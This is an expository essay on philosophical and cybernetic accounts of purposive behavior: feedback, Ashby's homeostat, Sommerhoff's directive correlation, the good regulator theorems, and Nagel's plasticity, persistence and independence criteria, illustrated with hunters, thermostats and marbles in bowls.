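The reply also widened the account, which did not help it. Nahas reports that Rosenblueth and Wiener now accepted that passive objects can be purposeful, and gave a compass needle and a weighted roulette wheel as examples. In 1943 a marble in a bowl had failed the first test because it does not supply the energy for its own movement. But if a compass needle that swings back to north counts as purposeful, it is hard to see why a marble that rolls back to the bottom should not.

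In his rejoinder, Taylor granted that the reply had cleared up some difficulties and that he should have stated his own view of purpose. He now proposed that behavior is purposeful when whatever is behaving desires some outcome and believes that the behavior will bring it about. The belief need not be conscious. A man whose chair collapses believed that it would hold him, even if he had never thought about it. Taylor added that people can know their purposes without observing their own behavior.

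Taylor's account restores the everyday meaning of purpose but excludes the thermostat and probably the frog. His allowance for unconscious beliefs also weakens the distinction he wanted to draw. If a man can believe something about a chair without having thought about it, the main evidence for his belief is that he sat down. Rosenblueth and Wiener had the same kind of evidence for the car's purpose.

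Taylor also remarked that the psychologists' old ally Ralph Barton Perry had reviewed a virtually identical thesis in 1917, with examples that included the thermostat and the steam-engine governor. Perry was not convinced because, as Nahas explains, he thought such a device responds to a change in a way that restores a balance, but that it is meaningless to say it responds in order to restore the balance. He reserved talk of means and ends for animals that have learned which acts work.

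### Where is the loop?

Taylor and his opponents disagreed about whether feedback amounts to purpose, but Wimsatt (1970) observed in *Some Problems with the Concept of ‘Feedback’* that both sides had accepted the concept of feedback more or less on intuition. People usually picture feedback as a loop in which a device's output returns to it as input. Taylor described it as the effects of an object's behavior acting back indirectly on the object to oppose whatever it is doing.

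Finding the feedback loop in a real system can be hard. Suppose water runs into a tank at 10 liters a minute, and a drain lets out 2 liters a minute for every centimeter of depth. At a depth of 5 centimeters the flows balance. If someone pours in a bucketful and raises the depth to 7, the drain lets out 14 liters a minute, and the water falls back toward 5. If someone scoops water out, the depth rises toward 5 again. The depth always moves toward 5 centimeters, at a rate proportional to its distance from that level. The equation for this has the same form as the equation for a machine that senses an error and corrects it.

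Most people would say that only the toilet tank has a feedback mechanism, although one could also draw a loop for the tank with the drain, with an arrow from depth to outflow and another from outflow back to depth. The difference is plausibly that the toilet tank's float and valve are separate parts with a link between them. If a plumber disconnects the link, the water will rise past its usual level and run into the overflow. The tank with the drain has no such link to disconnect, because the pressure that depends on the depth also pushes the water out.

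That answer is a problem for the 1943 account. An observer who records only the depth of the water sees both tanks recover from a disturbance, and has to open them to find out which one contains a regulator. If negative feedback depends on how the parts are connected, it is a functional notion in the authors' own sense, and they could not define it by input and output alone. They could drop the restriction to input and output and look inside, as engineers do anyway, but they would then need a rule for when two variables are separate enough for one to regulate the other. Gerd Sommerhoff was working on such a rule in the same years, and he did not think regulation always requires feedback.

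### Serving a purpose and having one

Other critics accepted negative feedback as a mechanism but denied that it was enough for purpose. In "Purposive Behavior and Cybernetics" (1950), C. West Churchman and Russell Ackoff, two American philosophers who later turned to management science, reserved purpose for things that can choose, meaning things that can pursue the same end in different ways in the same surroundings. A thermostat does not meet this definition because it has only one response at each temperature, whereas James's frog can try one side of the jar and then the other while the jar stays where it is.

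The philosopher Hans Jonas raised a different objection in "A Critique of Cybernetics" (1953), that the cyberneticians had confused serving a purpose with having one. A torpedo serves the purpose of the navy that fires it, and if it misses, only the navy has lost something. Jonas thought that purpose requires wanting as well as sensing and moving, the two abilities that feedback connects. He traced wanting to the precarious condition of living things. A feedback machine exists even when switched off, but an organism has to keep going to exist, so something is always at stake for it. Nahas similarly argues that goals must belong to an agent.

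The cyberneticians could answer that Jonas was asking where a goal comes from, while they were asking how to recognize one in action. A second torpedo, identical to the first but assembled by chance, would chase ships just as well. Jonas's link between purpose and survival also fits some animals poorly. Pacific salmon die after they spawn, so they hardly swim home to stay alive. His distinction does help explain why Rosenblueth and his coauthors had such difficulty with the gun and the machine that someone aims at a lamp, since in both cases the goal plainly belongs to the person aiming.

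### A machine that changes its own feedback

The British psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby had meanwhile built a machine that partly met the demand for choice. He called it the homeostat, after Cannon's word "homeostasis" for the steadiness of the body's internal conditions, and described it in *Design for a Brain* (1952). It had four connected units, each with a pivoting magnet. The angle of each magnet determined an electric current that went to all four units, including its own, and these currents turned the magnets. The strength and direction of each connection worked like the gain in the numerical example. Depending on these settings, the magnets either all returned to the center after a push or ran off to the ends of their range.

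A torpedo with the wrong gain misses, but Ashby's homeostat could change its own settings. When a magnet moved too far from the center, it triggered a switch that changed the unit's connections to one of 25 settings, which Ashby had taken from a table of random numbers. The switch kept changing the settings until the magnets stayed within bounds. The four switches together allowed 390,625 combinations. As a simpler example, suppose a machine has a single gain of 2.5 and an error limit of 20. Its error goes from 8 to −12 to 18 to −27, which is past the limit, so the machine draws a new gain at random. If it draws 3, the swings get worse and it draws again. If it draws 0.5, the error shrinks to −13.5 and then to −6.75, and the machine keeps that setting.

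Ashby called the quantities that have to stay within limits essential variables. In an animal they include body temperature and blood sugar. The homeostat had two kinds of feedback: an ordinary kind that acted on the magnets all the time, and a second that rewired the first when an essential variable went out of bounds. Ashby tested it by reversing one of the connections by hand, so that it pushed in the wrong direction instead of correcting. The magnets swung out of bounds, the switches moved, and the machine settled down with new connections that compensated for the reversal.

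A fixed thermostat cannot do this. If someone wired it backward, it would keep heating a hot room. The homeostat could respond differently to the same push because its earlier response had failed, which is close to what Tolman meant by docility. But it was a poor learner. It kept no record of settings that had worked, so if Ashby restored the original wiring, it had to search again. Random search also becomes impractical as a system grows. If 20 variables each have an even chance of settling at a random setting, and all must settle at once, the search takes about a million tries on average.

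The homeostat comes closer to Jonas's organism than a torpedo does, because its rewiring depends on variables that stand for the conditions of survival. At a conference in 1952, Ashby described the organism as a mechanism whose fundamental task is to stay alive, and compared its essential variables to the dials on a ship, whose readings have to stay within a certain range. Nahas objects that the dial readings have nothing to do with whether the ship continues to exist. The same is true of the homeostat, since Ashby chose the limits and a magnet that stayed outside them did the machine no harm.

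## What is directive correlation?

In *Analytical biology*, Sommerhoff (1950) proposed that behavior is purposive when an earlier event affects both the behavior and its surroundings, making them vary together so that the same outcome follows each time. He called this relation directive correlation. He wanted to explain how "blind, stupid, and by inclination chaotic, atoms" that follow only physical and chemical laws can combine into living things whose activities look purposeful.

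Conant and Ashby (1970) restated Sommerhoff's definition in *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model*, using the example of a hunter who fires at a pheasant as it flies past. The bird comes at different angles, and the hunter has to aim accordingly. The example contains all four parts of the definition.

| Part | When it occurs | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Coenetic variable (from the Greek *koinos*, "common") | First | The direction from which the bird appears |
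| Behavior | Later | The hunter's aim |
| Environmental event | At the same time as the behavior | The bird's flight path as the hunter fires |
| Focal condition | Last | The shot hits the bird |

The hunter's aim is directively correlated with the bird's path, with respect to the focal condition of hitting the bird, if some range of directions meets three conditions. A change of direction within the range must change both the path and the aim. The aim and path that result from any one direction must lead to a hit. The aim that belongs with one path must miss if the bird takes another. Sommerhoff also required the behavior and the environmental event to be independent, meaning that no physical law alone ties one to the other.

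Every cause in this definition comes before its effect. The bird's first appearance causes both the aim and the path, and the hit does not cause the aim. The definition covers both the shot the hunter actually fires and the shots he would have fired if the bird had come from elsewhere. Including these other shots makes it possible to distinguish a good shot from a lucky one.

### Three paths and three aims

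Suppose the bird can fly on the left, in the middle or on the right, and the hunter can aim at any of those places. A shot hits only if the aim matches the path. A rule assigns an aim to each path, for example "aim left if the bird is on the left, and otherwise aim at the middle." With three possible aims for each of three paths, there are 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 rules.

| Paths on which the rule hits | Number of rules |
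|---|---|
| All three | 1 |
| Exactly two | 6 |
| Exactly one | 12 |
| None | 8 |

The second row has six rules because the hunter can get any one of the three paths wrong, and can take either of two wrong aims on that path. In three of the twelve rules in the third row, the hunter always aims at the same place, so he hits on only one path.

The *range* of a directive correlation is the set of values of the coenetic variable over which the match holds, and its *degree* is greater when the range is wider. The rule that always hits has a range of three paths. Each of the six next-best rules has a range of two, so its degree is lower. A fixed aim has no directive correlation because it does not vary, even though it hits when the bird happens to fly that way.

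This also explains how an account of goals can allow for failure. A hunter using one of the six rules misses on one path, but there is still good reason to say he was trying to hit the bird, because his aim follows it on the other two paths.

A single hit is weak evidence. If the bird flies down the middle and the hunter hits it, nine of the 27 rules remain possible, and only one of them hits on every path. A hit on a second path reduces the nine to three, and a hit on the third leaves one. James's obstacle test similarly involved changing the circumstances to see whether the behavior changed with them. Sommerhoff's definition also specifies what the observer should vary, which is the earlier event on which both the behavior and the surroundings depend.

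Directive correlation requires that *only* matched pairs succeed. If the hunter stretches a net across the whole valley and points his gun wherever the bird goes, his aim follows the bird's path and he catches the bird every time. But he would have caught it with any other aim, so his aim is not directively correlated with the path with respect to catching the bird.

Conant and Ashby wrote the relation in the language of sets. Let *d* be a disturbance from a set *D*, which is their version of the coenetic variable. In their full example it includes the wind, the light and the hunter's posture as well as the angle of the bird. Each *d* leads to an event φ(*d*) in the system to be regulated, here the bird's path, and to an event ρ(*d*) in the regulator, here the aim. A function ψ gives the outcome of the two together. If *G* is the set of good outcomes, the regulator is a good one when

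ψ(ρ(*d*), φ(*d*)) is in *G*, for every *d* in *D*.

In the small example, ρ is the hunter's rule, and only one of the 27 rules satisfies the formula when *D* contains all three paths. The formula applies equally well to outcomes that an observer can only classify, because it does not require anything to be measurable on a scale. It can also cover regulators with memory, since the variables may depend on earlier times. Conant and Ashby thought the formula "undoubtedly covers the great majority of cases of accepted regulation."

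They credited Sommerhoff with the formulation, but their formula is weaker than his definition. It requires every actual pair to succeed but does not require the mismatched pairs to fail. With the net in place, every aim gives a good outcome, so the hunter who waves his gun satisfies the formula, as does one who leaves his gun at home. The formula also lacks an independence condition.

### Regulation before the error

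Sommerhoff's account readily covers the snake that strikes too fast for feedback, a case that was awkward for Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow. The frog's position just before the strike is the coenetic variable. It determines both where the snake aims and where the frog will be a moment later, and a strike in any other direction would miss. If the frog jumps mid-strike, the snake misses because the jump changes where the frog is but comes too late to change the snake's aim.

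The same analysis applies to the machine that someone sets to hit a lamp. The person sees where the lamp is and aims the machine at it, so the machine's course is directively correlated with the lamp's position until release. Moving the lamp after that has no effect on the course. The analysis shows which changes the person and machine together can adjust to, but it doesn't settle whether the goal belongs to the machine or to the person.

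Feedback is a special case of directive correlation. When someone opens a window on a cold day, the width of the opening affects how fast the room loses heat and, eventually, how long the furnace runs. The window affects the furnace only through the room's temperature. Conant and Ashby called this kind of regulation error-controlled, because the regulator gets its information about the disturbance from the error it has already produced. In cause-controlled regulation, the regulator gets that information directly from the disturbance.

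Conant and Ashby's example of a regulator that uses both is a cow. If a cow's blood cools, a center in its brain makes the muscles and liver produce more heat. This center is error-controlled, so it can respond only after the blood has cooled. But if an experimenter puts a sensitive thermometer in the cow's brain and blows ice-cold air past the animal, the temperature there rises without falling first, because the skin senses the cold air and the nervous system starts the extra heating before the blood can cool. They concluded that the error-controlled reflex ordinarily serves only as a reserve.

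Suppose cold air would lower the blood temperature by 1 degree. If the skin's warning triggers exactly enough extra heat to raise it by 1 degree at the same time, no error occurs. By contrast, an error-controlled regulator with a gain of 0.5, which removes half of the remaining error at each step, lets the temperature fall by 1 degree and then reduces the error to 0.5, 0.25 and so on. If a new gust arrives every few steps, the temperature never settles. For this reason, Conant and Ashby called error control a "primitive and demonstrably inferior method of regulation," and held that higher organisms have evolved toward using information about causes.

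They compared the two at their theoretical best, however. A real cause-controlled regulator has to sense every relevant cause and respond to each by the right amount. If the cow's skin triggers only 0.9 degrees' worth of heat when 1 degree's worth is needed, the blood ends up 0.1 degrees too cold, and a regulator that never measures blood temperature cannot correct the shortfall. A cow that drinks icy water also cools from inside, where the skin cannot detect it. The reserve reflex deals with both problems because it responds to a drop in blood temperature whatever the cause.

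An observer looking for purpose therefore cannot rely on seeing an error and its correction. The better the cow anticipates the weather, the less its blood temperature varies, so an observer who recorded only that temperature might conclude that nothing was disturbing the cow. The evidence for regulation is how much heat the cow produces when the weather changes, and what would happen to its temperature if it produced the wrong amount.

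### Seconds, lifetimes and generations

Sommerhoff's definition does not limit the time between the coenetic variable and the focal condition, and he applied it to immediate adjustment, learning and evolution. The hunter's aim and the cow's heating are immediate adjustments, which take seconds or minutes.

In learning, the coenetic variable belongs to the animal's past. In Macfarlane's flooded maze, the position of the food during training affected which turns the rats took when they later swam to it. It also affected where the food was on those later trials, since the experimenter kept putting it in the same place. If the food had been elsewhere from the start, the rats would have learned other turns and found it there. If the experimenter moves the food after training, the first run goes wrong in the same way as the snake's strike at a frog that has jumped.

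Evolution can produce the same pattern over many generations. Some hares, for example, turn white in winter. Long snowy winters in the past favored hares with white coats, and the same climate still covers the ground with snow. The past climate is the coenetic variable, the coat and the color of the ground are the pair that has to match, and the focal condition is that predators overlook the hare. A hare is hard to see when it is white on snow or brown on bare earth, and stands out when the colors don't match. No individual hare adjusts its coat to the ground. If the climate warms faster than the species can evolve, white hares will sit on brown earth, because the warming has changed the ground but not yet the coat.

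A correlation on one of these scales can also contain a correlation on another. Suppose some hunters learn to shoot with an ordinary gun and others with a trick gun, which sends the shot right when they aim left and left when they aim right. The rule for the ordinary gun is to aim where the bird is, while the rule for the trick gun is to aim to the opposite side when the bird is on the left or right path. A hunter who uses the rule that suits his gun hits the bird on all three paths, but one who uses the other rule hits it only on the middle path. The gun used in training therefore determines which rule a hunter learns and, if he keeps the gun, which rule he needs.

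Here an entire rule has to match, rather than a single aim. With each shot, the hunter immediately adjusts his aim to the target's path, following a rule that he adjusts more slowly to the gun. He can make the slower adjustment because his species evolved the ability to learn. The two kinds of feedback in Ashby's homeostat were two such levels of adjustment.

Directive correlations can also nest within a single act. The muscles of the hunter's arm adjust to the weight of the gun. The focal condition of that adjustment is a steady barrel, which the larger act of aiming depends on. Sommerhoff thought of an organism as a hierarchy of such relations. With this idea, biologists could describe how the parts of a living thing work together without invoking an entelechy. A complete description of even a simple act therefore has to include several focal conditions, each at its own level.

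### The good regulator theorem

Ashby's notebooks show his long interest in Sommerhoff. He copied out the sentence about the blind and stupid atoms in January 1952, and his index entry for *Directive correlation (Sommerhoff)* lists pages from 1958 to 1963. In 1958 he was expressing the idea in set theory, along with coordination, organization and regulation. He summarized a 1959 entry in the notebook he began that year, *Volume 22 of W. Ross Ashby's Journal*, as "Another way of writing Sommerhoff's directive correlation," and a 1961 entry as "Getting from simple equilibrium to directive correlation."

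Deriving directive correlation from equilibrium was a different project from Sommerhoff's. His independence condition exists largely to exclude cases of equilibrium such as a marble at rest in a bowl. The marble does satisfy the formula that Ashby published with Conant. A push displaces it, the slope produces a force that depends on the displacement, and the outcome is that the marble returns to the bottom unless the push throws it over the rim.

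Conant and Ashby's 1970 paper is famous for a theorem about regulators and models. They imagined a system whose events occur with fixed probabilities, and a regulator that responds to each event, perhaps at random. The event and the response together determine an outcome. They defined the best regulation as the kind that minimizes the entropy of the outcomes. Entropy here measures how widely the outcomes vary, and is zero when the same outcome always occurs. According to the theorem, the simplest regulator that achieves the minimum always makes the same response to the same event, so its responses are a function of what the system does. Conant and Ashby called such a regulator a model of the system.

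The proof is by contradiction. Suppose the best regulator sometimes responds to the same event in two different ways, and the two responses lead to different outcomes. Shifting some probability from the rarer outcome to the more common one would make the outcomes more uneven and so lower their entropy, but the entropy was already as low as possible. Therefore, all the regulator's responses to a given event must lead to the same outcome. The designer can then keep one response for each event and discard the others, which leaves a function from events to responses.

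Conant and Ashby concluded from this that anyone designing a regulator, for instance to manage the traffic around an airport, must build a model. They also thought that the brain, to the extent that it regulates successfully and efficiently, must learn by forming models of its surroundings, and they hoped this would be the basis for a "theoretical neurology."

The theorem supports a weaker claim. Despite the paper's title, it does not apply to every good regulator, because one that varies its responses at random can do equally well if the variations don't affect the outcome. Conant and Ashby admitted this and called such regulators unnecessarily complex. They also counted any function from events to responses as a model, even one that assigns the same response to every event. By this definition, the hunter who leaves his gun at home and relies on the net has a model of the pheasant.

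Entropy is also a poor substitute for the good set. Suppose the three flight paths are equally likely and the only outcomes are hit and miss. The rule that always hits has zero entropy, but so does each of the eight rules that never hit, because the outcome is always a miss. The rules that hit on one or two paths have an entropy of about 0.92 bits, which makes them worse by this standard than never hitting. Nine of the 27 rules are therefore optimal, and eight of those are useless to a hunter. In 1961 Ashby had summarized another notebook page on directive correlation with the words "It is often forgotten that planning must have a goal," but the criterion he and Conant chose for their theorem does not include one.

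### Attributing beliefs to a regulator

A newer theorem restores the good set and uses a richer notion of a model. In *A "good regulator theorem" for embodied agents*, Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025) observed that artificial life researchers have built many devices that perform tasks with no apparent model inside them. They asked when an observer could still interpret a regulator as having beliefs about its surroundings.

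Virgo and colleagues described an agent and its environment as two machines that affect each other in steps. The agent's internal state determines its action, which changes the environment. The environment then sends back a sensor reading, which changes the agent's state. An observer chooses which combined states of agent and environment count as good. The agent is a good regulator if this good set contains at least one group of states that the system never leaves once it has entered. They call such a group a regulating set. It plays much the same role as Sommerhoff's range, since it gives the conditions under which regulation succeeds.

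Suppose a room warms by 1 degree per step when its heater is on and cools by 1 degree per step when the heater is off. After each step, a thermostat turns the heater on if the temperature is 20 or below and off if it is 21 or above. The good set contains temperatures from 19 to 25. If the heater is on at 20 degrees, the room warms to 21 and the heater turns off. The room then cools to 20 and the heater turns on again. The two states "on at 20" and "off at 21" form a regulating set.

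An observer can attribute beliefs to the heater by listing the temperatures that go with each of its states. When it is on, it "believes" that the room is at 20 degrees, and when it is off, that the room is at 21. These beliefs change as a reasonable person's would. Someone who knew that the room was at 20 and the heater was on would expect 21 degrees next, which is the belief the observer attributes to the heater in its next state. Virgo and colleagues proved that an agent is a good regulator if and only if an observer can attribute beliefs to it in this way, such that the beliefs update consistently and always imply that the goal is being met.

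The beliefs depend on which regulating set the observer picks. The observer could also include "on at 19" and "off at 22", since both lead into the cycle. When on, the heater would then believe only that the room was at 19 or 20. Virgo and colleagues accept this. They regard beliefs and goals as part of a stance an observer takes toward a system, and think another observer might reasonably attribute different ones.

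They also accept that the model may be trivial, and give the example of a doorstop. It has only one state, so the belief an observer attributes to it never changes, yet it counts as a good regulator because the door stays open. Unlike Conant and Ashby, they do not conclude that designers must start by building a model.

Sommerhoff's original definition excludes the doorstop, because nothing about its behavior varies to suit the circumstances. The laws of mechanics make a doorstop push back harder when the wind pushes the door harder, so the two forces do not satisfy the independence condition. Generalizing Sommerhoff's idea gave his successors a simple formula and two theorems, but removed the features that made his definition specific to purposive behavior. The later definitions require only that something be kept within bounds, which a doorstop or a marble can do.

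### Who chooses the focal condition?

*Analytical biology* reached readers outside philosophy. The embryologist C. H. Waddington reviewed it for *Nature* under the title *The Logic of Adaptation* (Waddington, 1951). The title fits the book well, since Sommerhoff was analyzing what biologists mean by adaptation rather than reporting experiments. The psychiatrist John Bowlby, who developed attachment theory, signed and annotated his copy. Ernest Nagel later drew on Sommerhoff in his account of goal-directed systems.

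The main objection to Sommerhoff's account is that the analyst chooses both the focal condition and the range. A hunter who follows one of the six rules that hit the bird on two of the three paths is perfectly correlated with it if the analyst considers only those two paths, but not if the analyst includes the third. Two analysts who choose different ranges could therefore disagree about whether the same hunter meets the definition.

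Sommerhoff answered that once the analyst has fixed the focal condition and the range, the relation either holds or does not, whatever anyone thinks. This is a good answer for the range. The two analysts agree on where the hunter would hit or miss, and differ only about which cases to count. Similarly, a passenger walking along a train has one speed relative to the carriage and another relative to the track, but neither speed is a matter of opinion. The answer also improves on the 1943 paper, in which behavior was purposeful if someone "may" interpret it as directed to a goal. Sommerhoff's analyst can propose any goal, but the facts determine whether the relation holds for it.

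The choice of focal condition is more troublesome because there are so many options. Six of the 27 rules give a different aim for each path. One of these produces a hit on every path, three produce a hit on only one path, and two never produce a hit. An analyst can make the aim under any of the six perfectly correlated with the bird's path by defining the focal condition to suit that rule. For example, a hunter who aims at the middle when the bird is on the left, at the right when it is in the middle, and at the left when it is on the right always misses, but his aim is perfectly correlated with the bird's path with respect to producing exactly those three misses.

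Directive correlation does not require a purposive agent such as a hunter. Suppose that two puddles of the same shape lie on the same road. Rainfall determines both depths, but no physical law alone ties one depth to the other, since someone could scoop water out of one puddle. Let the focal condition be that the puddles are equally deep an hour after the rain stops. This condition is met over a wide range of rainfall, but it would not be met if one puddle had the depth produced by light rain and the other had the depth produced by heavy rain. The puddles are therefore directively correlated. The same reasoning applies to almost any two effects of a common cause if their agreement is chosen as the focal condition.

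Sommerhoff could accept that the puddles stand in the relation he defined, but say that no one has a reason to be interested in this case. Biologists study outcomes such as staying warm or escaping predators because an organism that fails to achieve them dies. But then survival, rather than directive correlation, distinguishes the hare's concealment from the equal depth of two puddles. Adding survival to the definition would exclude the puddles, but also the thermostat, which Sommerhoff wanted his account to cover.

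## How do plasticity and persistence define a goal-directed system?

To apply directive correlation, an analyst has to find an earlier event that affects both the behavior and its surroundings. In *Scientific Explanation* (1953), the Cambridge philosopher Richard Braithwaite defined goal-directedness by how wide a range of conditions would still let a system reach its goal, which doesn't require finding such an event.

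Braithwaite started with a system in some initial state. He used the term "field conditions" for everything in the surroundings that causally affects the system. The initial state and the field conditions together determine a chain of events, which may or may not end in the goal. The system's *variancy* with respect to that goal is the set of all field conditions under which the chain does end in the goal. *Plasticity* is the size of this set.

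Suppose a salmon is at the mouth of a river where only three things matter: whether the water is high or low, whether it is clear or muddy, and whether a weir is open or shut. This gives eight possible sets of field conditions. If the fish would reach its natal stream under six of them, those six are its variancy. A second fish that gets home only when the water is clear and the weir is open has a variancy of two, so it is less plastic.

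According to the Nature Institute's *Goal-Directed Activity in Life*, one of E. S. Russell's earlier rules for directive activity is that the same goal "may be reached in different ways, and from different beginnings". Braithwaite separated these two ideas, counting the circumstances in which the goal comes about and ignoring how many means the system uses. His approach avoids the question of whether Macfarlane's rats used one means or two, because any observer can agree that they reached the food both when the maze was flooded and when it was dry.

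A variancy, however, lists only the conditions under which the goal comes about, not why it comes about in each. The hunter's net across the valley catches the pheasant on all three flight paths, so all three belong to its variancy, although the net does not adjust to the bird. Braithwaite used the concept of plasticity as early as 1947, and Kodaj builds on that version in *The Metaphysics of Spooky Teleology* to define a kind of teleology that most physicalists would deny exists. The concept fits both accounts because it does not specify what brings the goal about.

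### Nagel's model

The variancy does not include an adjustment inside the system. Ernest Nagel added one in *The Structure of Science* (1961). In Tugby's account, the model begins with a system S, its environment E and a goal state G that S has or can have. G must be distinctive of the system as a whole. Nagel then identified the parts of S that make a causal difference to G, such as A, B and C, and gave each a variable for its state. The state of S at any moment is the list of these variables' values.

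Suppose a kitchen stays at its goal state of 20 degrees as long as it gains 10 units of heat an hour. The stove supplies A units, a gas furnace B and an electric heater C, so the kitchen stays in its goal state when A + B + C = 10. The cook then turns up the stove, which increases A.

| Stage | A (stove) | B (furnace) | C (heater) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At first | 5 | 3 | 2 | 10 |
| The cook turns up the stove | 7 | 3 | 2 | 12 |
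| The furnace responds | 7 | 1 | 2 | 10 |

Nagel called the change in the stove a *primary variation*, meaning one that would take the system out of G if the other parts stayed as they were. The change in the furnace, which makes up for it, is an *adaptive variation*. A system is "directively organized" toward G if its parts respond to primary variations in this way, so that some time later the system is still in G or on its way back. To cover changes in the surroundings, Nagel added a variable for the environment. If someone opens a window and the kitchen loses 2 more units an hour, the three sources must supply a total of 12.

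In this model, a system can be more or less directively organized. If the furnace could supply only between 2 and 4 units and the heater always supplied 2, the kitchen could compensate only for stove settings from 4 to 6. A furnace with a wider range would make the kitchen more directively organized. Tugby notes that Nagel and Braithwaite both treated this as a matter of degree, so they did not have to specify how many disturbances a system must overcome.

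If each source can supply any whole number of units from 0 to 10, there are 1,331 combinations, and only 66 of them add up to 10. A kitchen whose settings varied at random would have the right total about 5 percent of the time. This calculation assumes that any value of one variable can occur with any value of the others, which Nagel required, at least within limits. According to Bedau (1992), in *Goal-directed systems and the good*, Nagel suggested in 1961 that the requirement was a routine way to avoid redundant descriptions. Temperatures in Celsius and Fahrenheit, for instance, can't vary separately, so a description of the kitchen needs only one of them.

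Nagel's definition does not specify the mechanism that produces the adaptive variation, so it covers both error-controlled regulators, such as thermostats, and cause-controlled ones, such as the cow's response to cold air on its skin.

### Blood water and the three requirements

In two lectures published in 1977 as "Teleology Revisited", Nagel restated his view of goal-directed systems as three requirements. A system is *plastic* with respect to a goal state if it can reach that state by alternative paths or from different starting points. It is *persistent* if, within limits, it adjusts its behavior when something inside or outside it threatens to prevent the goal state. Its variables must also be *orthogonal*, or independent, which means that the value of one at a given moment is compatible with any value of the others at that moment. Nagel adapted this last requirement from Sommerhoff.

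His main example was the water in human blood, which stays at about 90 percent. In Bedau's summary, the system's two main parts are the kidneys, which take water out of the blood, and the muscles, which release water into it. When someone drinks a glass of water, the proportion rises, so the kidneys remove water faster and the muscles release less. When someone sweats, the kidneys remove water more slowly and the muscles release more. The system is plastic because it can return to 90 percent from above or below, and persistent because each change in the kidneys and muscles offsets the disturbance that caused it.

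Plasticity and persistence overlap, but some processes lack one of them. According to Suppes (2012), in *Reflections on Ernest Nagel's 1977 Dewey Lectures*, Nagel did not count the knee jerk as goal-directed, because it isn't persistent. The leg kicks when a doctor taps the tendon, but if someone holds the shin still, the reflex doesn't produce a different movement to raise the foot.

Both properties can be tested by experiment. Tugby (2024), in *The property of goal-directedness*, gives the example of a falcon in a grassy field. To test for plasticity, an observer can release the falcon in different places and see whether it still heads for its prey. The test for persistence is whether it changes course when the prey moves or something gets in the way. Neither test requires knowing what goes on inside the falcon or using the word "goal" to describe its behavior.

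Tugby also mentions two critics, Andrew Woodfield and Douglas Ehring, who doubted that everything with a goal has to be plastic and persistent. One example, from Ehring, involves a lottery. Lotteries could be a problem for the criteria because someone who buys a single ticket in order to win has a goal, but can do nothing to make up for the wrong numbers once the draw begins. More often, though, critics have argued that the two criteria are too broad.

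### The marble in the bowl

A marble in a bowl is plastic because it returns to the bottom from any side, and persistent because it returns after any push too weak to send it over the rim. A pendulum that settles after a gust of wind is also plastic and persistent. Nagel admitted that the same holds for "well nigh all processes in which some equilibrium state is restored", and that if all of these had goals, the concept "would not be differentiating, and would therefore be superfluous".

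He relied on the independence condition to exclude them. Near the bottom of a smoothly curved bowl, the force that pulls the marble back is roughly proportional to its distance from the center, so it is twice as strong at 2 centimeters as at 1. The marble is never 2 centimeters out while the force is still what it was at 1. But in the kitchen, the stove can be at 7 while the furnace is still at 3, as in the second row of the table. The furnace then has to change to restore the total, whereas under the laws of mechanics the force on the marble changes as soon as the marble moves.

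In *Teleology* (1976), Woodfield pointed out the difficulty with requiring the variables to be independent. In a goal-directed system that works properly, the compensating variable depends on the disturbance. A thermostat turns the furnace down because the stove has warmed the room, and the kidneys speed up because the person drank. If independence means that neither variable depends on the other, the condition excludes every regulator that works.

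If Nagel had answered that thermostats take time to respond, so that the furnace really does have the wrong value for a while, he would have made a system's goal depend on its being slow. A cow whose skin triggered exactly enough heat at exactly the right time would have no goal, but it would have one if it reacted late.

Nagel distinguished what the laws of nature require from what the structure of the system produces. His example was Watt's governor, whose arms spread as the engine speeds up. If someone unhitches the governor from the engine, "any speed of the engine is compatible with any spread of the ...". The laws of nature alone do not tie the two together, so the dependence must come from the way the engineer has connected them. Nagel's revised condition was that the disturbing and compensating variables must be independent except for the balance that the system itself brings about.

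Bedau replied that a bowl has a structure too. If someone shatters it or slices off its sides, displacing the marble no longer produces a force that pushes it back. So the balance between push and return depends partly on how the marble and the bowl are arranged, just as the balance in the engine depends on the linkage. The marble therefore has a goal under Nagel's revised condition.

The marble's position and the force on it are as independent as the engine's speed and the spread of the governor's arms, because the laws of mechanics determine the force only when combined with the shape of the surface. A defender of Nagel might object that dismantling the two systems has different results. Once the governor is unhitched, its arms can have any spread at any engine speed, but a marble on a flat table has no restoring force at any position, so there is no force left to vary independently. But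 the flat table is only one alternative to the bowl. A potter could have made the bowl steeper or shallower, or made a dome, on which the marble would roll away from the center. Across these shapes, a marble 2 centimeters from the center could experience a wide range of forces in either direction.

### Does complexity make the difference?

Independence could also hold between other pairs of variables, and Nagel did not make clear which pairs he meant. Okasha calls the requirement "somewhat obscure". Bedau worked through several versions of the requirement, guided by the thought that a marble might be too simple to have a goal. Three of these versions concern the number of independent variables and how they work together.

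| Requirement | What it excludes | Bedau's counterexample |
|---|---|---|
| At least two independent variables govern the system | A marble in a bowl; a simple pendulum | A pendulum on a rubber band passes, because its length changes with the temperature |
| At least two independent forces restore the goal state | The rubber-band pendulum | A steel bob above a magnet passes, because both gravity and magnetism pull it back |
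| The independent restoring forces also work in coordination | The magnetic pendulum | The blood system fails, because the kidneys and muscles each respond only to the blood |

Bedau notes that most real pendulums resemble the rubber-band pendulum, because their air resistance and rod length change independently of gravity. A requirement that excludes only frictionless pendulums therefore admits nearly all actual ones.

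Bedau also considered a condition, which he credits to the philosopher Robert Van Gulick, that the causal connection between the disturbance and the restoring force must not be simple and direct. To refute it, he imagined a very complicated pendulum. Its steel bob hangs on a rubber band above a magnet powered by a generator at a distant waterfall, and the band's temperature depends on how many vehicles are on the Golden Gate Bridge. Bedau held that no amount of such machinery would give a pendulum a goal.

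This example does not quite meet the condition it is supposed to refute. The waterfall and the traffic affect how strongly the pendulum pulls back, but neither responds when someone pushes the bob, so the connection between the push and the pull is as direct as before. An engineer could make it indirect by adding a sensor to measure the bob's position and a circuit to adjust the magnet's current in response. But then the pendulum would contain a regulator, and people would have the same reason to attribute a goal to it as to a thermostat.

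The most promising form of the independence condition therefore requires a link that someone could cut while leaving the variables on both sides free to change. The governor has such a link, and so does the toilet tank, between its float and its valve. The bowl does not, because the same surface both holds the marble up and pushes it back. Tugby reports a related point by the philosopher Justin Garson, that a ball is the same all the way through, whereas systems that clearly have goals contain distinct parts that do different jobs. Tugby suggests that negative feedback may be one mechanism that satisfies Nagel's condition.

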